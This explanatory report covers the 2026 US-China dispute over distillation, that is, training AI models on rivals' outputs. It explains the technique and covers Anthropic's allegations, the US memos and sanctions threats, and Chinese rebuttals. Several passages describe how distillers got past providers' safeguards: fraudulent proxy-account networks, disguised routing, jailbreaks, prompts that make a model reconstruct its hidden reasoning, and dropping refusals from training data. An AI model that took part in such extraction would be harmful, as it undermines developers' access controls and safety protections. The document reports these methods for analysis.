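# China's threat to retaliate over US accusations of AI technology theft, September 2026

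## What distillation is and who is arguing about it

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments quarrelled publicly over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September three US security agencies issued a joint cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract the capabilities of American frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. China's Commerce Ministry answered on 9 September that the charge had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry said China would take countermeasures, its official term for penalties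 in response to another country's restrictions, if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation. It added that China was still willing to hold the AI talks that, by its account, the two presidents had agreed to. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to her ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026).

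Both governments accept that distillation is an ordinary technique. The US agencies called it "legitimate and useful", and the Commerce Ministry called it a "neutral technical method". They disagree about how Chinese companies obtained the outputs, in what quantity, and whether any rule forbade it.

### The original method

Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, named distillation in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks, or ensembles of several networks whose predictions were averaged, and they cost too much to run for large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown how to compress an ensemble's knowledge into a single small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed a more general method, in which researchers train the large system first and then train a small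 network to reproduce its outputs. Researchers now usually call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

The useful part of those outputs is the probability that the teacher gives to the wrong answers. An image classifier shown a BMW will put nearly all its probability on "BMW", but it will also give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratio between those two small probabilities contains information about how the teacher generalises, which an ordinary training label of "BMW" does not provide.

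The trouble is that such probabilities are often so close to zero that they barely affect training. The fix is a number called the temperature. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution. In a language model the possible answers are tokens, the units of text (about three quarters of an English word each) in which such models read and write. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing the scores by 2 first makes them 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities come out as follows:

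| Token | Score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The ranking stays the same, but the lower-ranked choices now have enough weight for a student model to learn that A is the best choice, B is a near miss, and C is worse.

For each training example, the researchers run the teacher at a high temperature and record the softened probabilities. They then run the student on the same example at the same temperature and adjust its parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Where they know the correct answer, they add a second, more lightly weighted term to the training objective that rewards the student for getting it right. After training, the student goes back to temperature 1.

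On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one setting, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. Its only information about threes came from the small probability the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

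Hinton and colleagues also distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one. The single network kept more than 80% of the ensemble's improvement in accuracy at classifying short stretches of sound. In every case they owned the teacher and could read any number inside it.

### Distillation through an API

An outsider has much less to work with. Companies sell access to their models through an API, a paid interface through which software sends requests and gets answers back, with a bill for each token. What comes back is generally finished text. The full table of probabilities stays on the provider's servers. The outsider therefore uses a cruder form of distillation, which goes roughly like this:

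1. Write prompts, or have a model generate them, that exercise the wanted skill, such as debugging code.
2. Send them to the teacher and store the answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers and pair the rest with their prompts.
4. Fine-tune the student on the pairs. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that already works, here so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's answer.

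In the example above, the teacher would most often return token A, and the student's target would give A a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The target would no longer show that B was a plausible alternative. A distiller can recover some of this lost information by collecting more outputs. If the teacher samples its answers at temperature 1, repeating the same prompt a hundred times should produce B about twelve times. In practice, it makes more sense to send many different prompts. The student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and partly on the computing power available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. That is why accusations of distillation often include counts of accounts, exchanges and tokens.

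Distillers can use a teacher model for more than copying its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A strong model can supply both the tasks and the scores. The US developer Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had seen requests that made its model Claude grade answers against a rubric, and that distillers also use such models to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. Anthropic counts this as distillation even though the student may never imitate the teacher's sentences, which makes the term much broader than it was in 2015.

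The most prized outputs are chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is a single number, a student model trained only on that answer has two or three tokens to learn from, and they don't show how to reach it. A few pages of reasoning can contain thousands of tokens, from which the student can also learn how to choose a method, do the calculation and catch mistakes.

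Providers know this, and most hide the full chain of thought from users, so distillers try to get a substitute. They can ask the model to show its working, correct a draft chain of thought, or grade an answer and explain its criteria in full. Anthropic described prompts that gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. The reconstruction may not match the model's original computation, but it is still a worked solution by a strong model, which is most of what matters for training.

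None of these requests looks suspicious by itself. A student revising for an exam also asks for worked solutions, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method it lists has benign uses. According to Anthropic, the sign of distillation is hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### Distilling one's own model and distilling a rival's

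AI companies routinely distil their own models, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. They can use the teacher's probabilities, internal activations and unedited chains of thought, and they have already paid to develop the teacher. A company that distils a rival's model without permission usually has only the text an API returns, but it avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce that text.

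Proper and improper distillation can involve identical computation on the student's side, so the algorithm alone can't distinguish them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them by permission. It calls distillation "authorized" when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model, and "adversarial" when it involves covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms. The forum and Anthropic also argue that distillation poses a safety risk, because the student may pick up a dangerous skill without the teacher's safeguards against misusing it. This is plausible, since a distiller chooses which outputs to train on and can leave out the refusals, but the argument comes from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

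People tend to describe unauthorized distillation in words that already judge it. Anthropic writes of "attacks" and the US agencies of "malicious" distillation. According to Caixin Global, American officials and executives have long complained that the volume and targeting of the Chinese campaigns amount to stealing. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice for "mutual learning among AI models". That phrase fits an exchange between open models better than it fits distillation from a model whose developer has expressly refused permission.

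### Closed models, open-weight models and terms of use

How much a distiller can get depends on how the developer releases the teacher. The parameters of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, charge for it, refuse it or ban the account. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot then see who uses it or take it back. The user can also read the complete probabilities at any temperature, and so can use the full 2015 method if the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens.

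The leading American models are mostly closed, while Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights. The Commerce Ministry emphasized this contrast on 9 September. But in August 2026 the US company Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and advertised its use of distillation throughout the training, according to Caixin Global.

Developers of closed models also limit access by contract, including who may be a customer. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates, and named distillation among its reasons. RTÉ reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, although some users there reached American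 chatbots through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

The other limit is on what customers may do with the answers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using the service to train competing AI models. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses forbids customers from using its output to develop competing models, with certain exceptions. Its *Europe Terms of Use* impose the same ban on individual users and also forbid extracting output automatically. These clauses apply equally to American and Chinese companies.

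Both companies' business terms also make the customer the owner of the output, but a customer who trains a rival model on that output still breaks the contract. Whether doing so would also break any law is unsettled. A Chinese developer faces both the training ban and the geographic restrictions. It cannot openly become a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, so it can only get their models' outputs through an intermediary or a disguised account. The Commerce Ministry objects to the limits themselves, and called broad geographic restrictions an unfair term that dominant companies impose on users.

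### The parties

The three agencies behind the advisory all work on security. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their computer systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and foreign espionage. Other parts of the US government handle trade sanctions and export controls.

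China's Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy and takes questions from foreign reporters at regular press conferences. The Commerce Ministry, which made the threat, handles trade policy, export controls and economic countermeasures, so it can carry the threat out. At a press conference in June 2026, it defended a decision to put ten US entities on an export-restriction list.

The six companies that the agencies named differ a good deal in size and business:

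- DeepSeek became famous abroad in early 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also develops the Qwen family of models.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes the M2 model.
- StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models.
- Z.AI, formerly known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

The agencies listed American models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each said in February 2026 that distillers had targeted them, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026).

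Other American companies defend distillation. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, they called distillation an essential technique and urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorized data acquisition. The Trump administration also tried to distinguish the two. That same week it backed open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

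American customers also have a stake in the dispute. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have been gaining users in the US, some of whom find them cheaper and more efficient than American models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the news agency's requests for comment on the advisory.

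## January 2025 to July 2026: from company complaints to threats of sanctions

### DeepSeek's R1 and the first suspicions

American suspicions of Chinese distillation go back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost, which rattled US markets. DeepSeek had built R1 on its own earlier model, V3, whose full training took only 2.8 million hours of chip time, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*. Two thousand chips could supply that in about two months. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s, which companies could legally sell to China for a few months in 2023 until a new US rule stopped the sales.

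One explanation was that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models" (Associated Press, via WYSU, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*). OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

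The government, though, focused on hardware. US authorities opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls by buying chips through Singapore, NDTV reports. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who had led a House panel overseeing those controls, said R1 should have been a "wake-up call" about selling advanced chips to China.

Officials in Washington cared which explanation was right because the chip controls were meant to keep Chinese developers behind. If DeepSeek had matched American models through its own engineering, on the limited chips it could get, the controls were not working very well. If it had taken the hard part from OpenAI's outputs, the controls might still be working, and the problem was its access to those outputs. Officials who favoured export controls therefore wanted to hear the American developers' argument.

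### The February 2026 disclosures

OpenAI took its complaint to Congress on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. FDD, in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), reported that OpenAI also released the memo publicly. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.)

In the memo, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways round its access restrictions, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It said they reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", intermediary services that pass on a request and hide where it came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically query American models and collect the outputs for distillation. Reuters asked DeepSeek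 and its parent company, High-Flyer, about the memo and got no immediate answer.

OpenAI described its evidence cautiously, saying it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). It used stronger language about what the activity amounted to, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and saying China should not advance "autocratic AI" by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation". By then, OpenAI was presenting what had been a dispute over a customer's breach of contract as a contest between political systems.

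Anthropic published its own accusation eleven days later, on 23 February, with numbers. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and broke the total down by company:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic tied them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; rewording politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
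| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; coordinating several tools | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators, with timings checked against MiniMax's public product roadmap |

("Agentic" describes a model that works through a task of many steps by itself, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, as distinct from its text.)

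DeepSeek had been the chief suspect for a year, yet it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's count, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, however. Some of the DeepSeek requests were for reconstructed reasoning or for grades, which may be far more useful for training a reasoning model than the same number of ordinary coding requests. Others were for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

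Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence". Besides the metadata, it compared network addresses and looked for signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading requests across many accounts so that more get through and each account is less conspicuous. It described these records but did not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

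Anthropic got its clearest view of a distillation campaign from the MiniMax case, because it detected the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, a distiller with accounts and prompts already in place can start collecting from a new model almost at once. The point came up again in July, when people argued over whether Moonshot would have had time to distil Fable.

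Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the three companies instead bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell American models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect.

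Anthropic then explicitly defended export controls on chips. It wrote that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and so was not evidence that the controls were failing, as people had thought. It added that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, which made distillation a further reason to restrict them. Anthropic had long supported export controls, and this reasoning would let it count almost any Chinese success in their favour. A campaign of 13 million exchanges shows that somebody valued the outputs, but not how much of the finished model came from them.

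Anthropic said it was building detection tools, tightening checks on educational and start-up accounts, and sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities. It ended the announcement by saying that no company could solve the problem alone and calling on cloud providers and policymakers to act too.

### The White House memo and the State Department cable

The White House took up the complaint two months later. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The campaigns used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get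 a model to ignore its restrictions.

Kratsios did not name any company in the memo, as Defense One noted. He committed the administration to four things, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026):

- telling American AI companies what it knew about the tactics and the actors;
- helping those companies coordinate against the campaigns;
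- working with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping industrial-scale distillation;
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

Only the last of these was a threat, and the word "exploring" made it a weak one. Just Security, whose contributor had argued in March for putting the laboratories on a trade blacklist, defended the vagueness, arguing that a government can bargain with penalties if it keeps its discretion over them. It also granted that Washington's record on Chinese intellectual-property cases gave sceptics reason to doubt that anything would follow. The promise to help companies coordinate addressed their uncertainty about antitrust law, which was limiting what they told one another. They are competitors, but they can catch more proxy networks if they share information.

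Even with shared information, unauthorized distillation is hard to detect. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that separating it from the mass of legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

Kratsios said that distillation let foreign companies release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks for much less money, and that it could strip out security protections and the mechanisms meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". But he also said that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in what they produced, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. These descriptions are in tension, though both could be true of a model that had copied the abilities the benchmarks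 measure and little else. The weaker the copies are, the less reason there is to call them a strategic threat.

On 24 April, the State Department instructed American diplomats around the world to warn their host governments about "adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. It also sent Beijing a formal message. The cable to diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. Diplomats were to explain that models made through "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns" appear to perform comparably on some benchmarks and cost far less, but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system", as Reuters quoted the cable in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The warning also served as advice to buyers, because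 many of the host governments had businesses that were choosing between cheap Chinese models and expensive American ones.

An account from Fudan University in Shanghai described these moves, along with a Senate hearing on "Stealth Stealing", as extending the older American complaint about intellectual-property theft to distillation. It predicted that later export controls and sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had also unanimously backed a sanctions bill on 22 April.

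China's first replies were short. Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, WYSU reports. On 24 April Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the American claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to "stop technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In the reported remarks, neither man discussed the accounts or the proxy services, or threatened to retaliate. Trump was due in Beijing the next month for a summit with Xi Jinping, and both governments had reason to avoid escalating the dispute.

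### Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against it. The company said the operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters on 24 June in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. If the accusation is accurate, Kratsios's memo did not stop the campaign, which had started the day before he signed it and continued for six weeks afterwards.

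That is far more than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic had attributed to three companies together in February. It averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 for each of the 25,000 accounts. A programmer working with Claude can easily send that many in a morning. This explains why Anthropic so strongly emphasizes finding coordination between accounts, because a limit on each account's use would hardly have slowed the campaign unless it was low enough to annoy real customers.

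The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the requests concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, and that Anthropic also informed White House officials. In the letter, Anthropic warned that distillation could help China sooner reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

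That month, the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, a designation that Alibaba is challenging. The Commerce Department held off placing DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged DeepSeek a national security risk. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter, the department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because it feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere would deploy them. Anthropic, the company that had complained most loudly about Chinese access to its models, responded by disabling Mythos and Fable worldwide.

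### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot changed the politics on 16 July by releasing Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot said made it the largest open-weight system, and it can take in a million tokens at once. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests run by the evaluator Arena preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see. The models it beat there included Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

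It was also cheap, and within days the administration was under pressure to respond. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open-source models, though officials distanced themselves from the story, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would check prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs of theft from American companies. If it found any, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft".

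Bessent did not yet know the result of the inquiry he was describing. Kratsios gave one on 22 July, writing on X that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Acharya and Chiacu reported the post for Reuters the same day in *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also gives 22 July in *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026). At least one outlet has dated the remark to June, which can't be right because Moonshot had not yet released K3.

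He alleged that Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and that it switched between several means of access to avoid detection. He also said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's powerful GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The chip allegation fell under US export controls on advanced chips, whereas nobody had settled whether distilling a rival's model broke any American law.

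*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that outputs from Fable 5 had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed over whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to use them. The June restrictions also complicate the question, because nobody could query Fable for at least part of the period before K3's release. In February, Anthropic had tied 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the charge easier to believe, but those exchanges took place months earlier and can't show what Moonshot took from Fable.

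Others with some knowledge of the matter were more guarded or addressed a slightly different issue. Sarah Heck, a policy executive at Anthropic, said that Chinese theft of American models "creates serious national security risks for the United States", which could be true however Moonshot trained K3. Axios reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the internal design of the network. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, attributed much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. None of this settles the matter, because a company can redesign its network and still train it on a rival's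 answers.

"We support open-source AI and the innovation it unlocks," Bessent posted hours after Kratsios. "But open source is not open season on American IP." He warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" where Chinese companies' covert, industrial-scale distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft". Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) quotes the post, which names no company. The target was fairly clear, since the post came straight after Kratsios's accusation. An earlier Reuters story, published in The Standard, said Bessent was considering penalties against Moonshot specifically.

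The Treasury, Bessent's department, imposes financial sanctions, which can cut a company off from American banks and business partners. The Commerce Department runs the Entity List, and American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods and technology to anyone on it. Reuters reported that a listing could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services. Chinese officials knew what the list could do because Washington had made it a central part of its campaign against the telecommunications company Huawei, starting in 2019.

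Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, also accused Chinese companies of intellectual-property theft that week. Three months earlier, Kratsios had promised to "explore" measures against foreign actors he did not name. Now four senior officials were publicly accusing Chinese companies, and one had named possible penalties.

### Beijing's answers in July

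China had already been presenting itself that month as the champion of open AI. Moonshot showed K3 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping gave the opening speech on 17 July. Xi repeated China's objection to what he called the "overstretching" of national security concerns, according to Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin spoke the next day at a meeting on AI governance attended by representatives from about 80 countries and international organizations. He called for openness, "win-win cooperation" and AI that is secure and controllable, according to the summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). According to the same summary, he also invited all countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization,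 which China is promoting.

Liu Bin's remarks are better read as the general position China took into the argument than as a reply to the distillation charge, although they are sometimes presented as one. They came four days before Kratsios accused Moonshot, and the ministry's summary does not mention distillation. China's position that AI should be open and shared implies that a country is in the wrong if it keeps its best models closed and punishes others for learning from them.

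China's embassy in Washington first replied directly on 22 July, when spokesperson Liu Chang called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and told "relevant individuals" to stop discrediting China's achievements in AI. The next day DW reported that Beijing was calling the threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying".

The Commerce Ministry entered the dispute on Monday 27 July. It said that the American accusations "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice", and called them a typical form of "AI hegemonism". The ministry's official English version of the statement is titled *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, and Sinocism (2026) prints the Chinese original beside a translation.

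The ministry said that Chinese companies had released their models very close to the release dates of frontier American ones, and that some Chinese models had already taken the lead in certain capabilities. It implied that nobody can copy a model that has barely come out, or overtake a rival by copying it. Both points have some merit. If Moonshot had only a few weeks with Fable, it could not have built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters around Fable's answers. But distillers usually fine-tune a model that already works, and Anthropic said that MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day. K3's lead in front-end coding is good evidence that Moonshot did work of its own, but it does not show where K3's other skills came from.

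The ministry said nothing specific about the legal side on this occasion. It said more about double standards, claiming "it is understood" that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models in their own research and training, but it named none of them. The Associated Press had reported in April that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on an open-weight Moonshot model. Anysphere started from parameters that Moonshot had published for anyone to use, which is different from the practice Anthropic complained about, involving fraudulent accounts and outputs taken against its terms.

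In June Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that it was ironic for companies to claim fair use when they train on public data and then impose restrictive terms on distillation. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Anthropic was about to start paying authors under a $1.5 billion settlement over books it had downloaded illegally. The Commerce Ministry did not raise this inconsistency on 27 July, though it would have suited the ministry's case better than the argument it used.

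The ministry said nearly 200 US start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, because losing them would make American companies less competitive. It added that some large multinationals had called distillation a widely used industry technique, probably referring to Jensen Huang's July letter. Citing American companies was shrewd, since sanctions on Moonshot might hurt its American users too. But the start-ups wanted to keep using models they depended on, which is not evidence of how Moonshot trained its models.

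CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries distil all the time. The two claims are compatible, but the second makes the denial less informative, because a government that considers distillation normal has little reason to find out whether its companies did it.

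The ministry then warned that China would take "all necessary measures to firmly safeguard its legitimate rights and interests" in response to "any action that causes substantive harm to China's interests". An accusation alone would not meet that condition, and an investigation that ended without a penalty probably would not either, but adding Moonshot to the Entity List almost certainly would. The ministry did not say how it would measure harm or what measures it would take, which left its options as open as Bessent had left his with the phrase "on the table".

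Reuters reported the ministry's July warning as a threat of countermeasures, which is a fair account of its meaning. But the word "countermeasures" does not appear in the Chinese statement or the official English version, and the ministry did not use it in response to American action on distillation until September. In the July statement, the ministry also asked Washington to listen to "objective and rational voices" in both countries' industries, and said it hoped the United States would carry out the consensus the two presidents had reached and strengthen dialogue on AI.

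## May to August 2026: an agreement to hold AI talks and two rounds of Chinese retaliation

The Commerce Ministry's July and September statements on distillation combined a warning with an appeal to what Xi and Trump had agreed in May. The two leaders had agreed on little about AI, and their governments described the agreement differently from the start. The warning was more credible than it would have been a year earlier, because in June and August China penalized American companies and organizations in response to US restrictions on Chinese ones.

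### The Beijing summit

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. AI was a pressing subject largely because Anthropic's Mythos had exposed major security weaknesses in software, which banks were urgently repairing. While the leaders were still meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). He said they would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He also said he doubted there would be any such discussions if China were ahead, and that Washington would write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then take it to the rest of the world.

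Neither government mentioned AI in its first full account of the summit. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), given on the evening of 15 May, covers Taiwan, trade, Ukraine and student exchanges. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days later, lists the administration's gains: 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, Chinese promises on rare earths, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The omission is odd because Bessent had ranked the AI protocol among the visit's three most important achievements, and the other two, on trade and investment, are the centrepiece of the fact sheet.

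China announced the AI dialogue on 19 May, in answer to a reporter's question at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that Washington issued no matching statement at the time. On the flight home from the summit, Trump had described little beyond cooperation on shared AI safety standards, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed export controls on chips.

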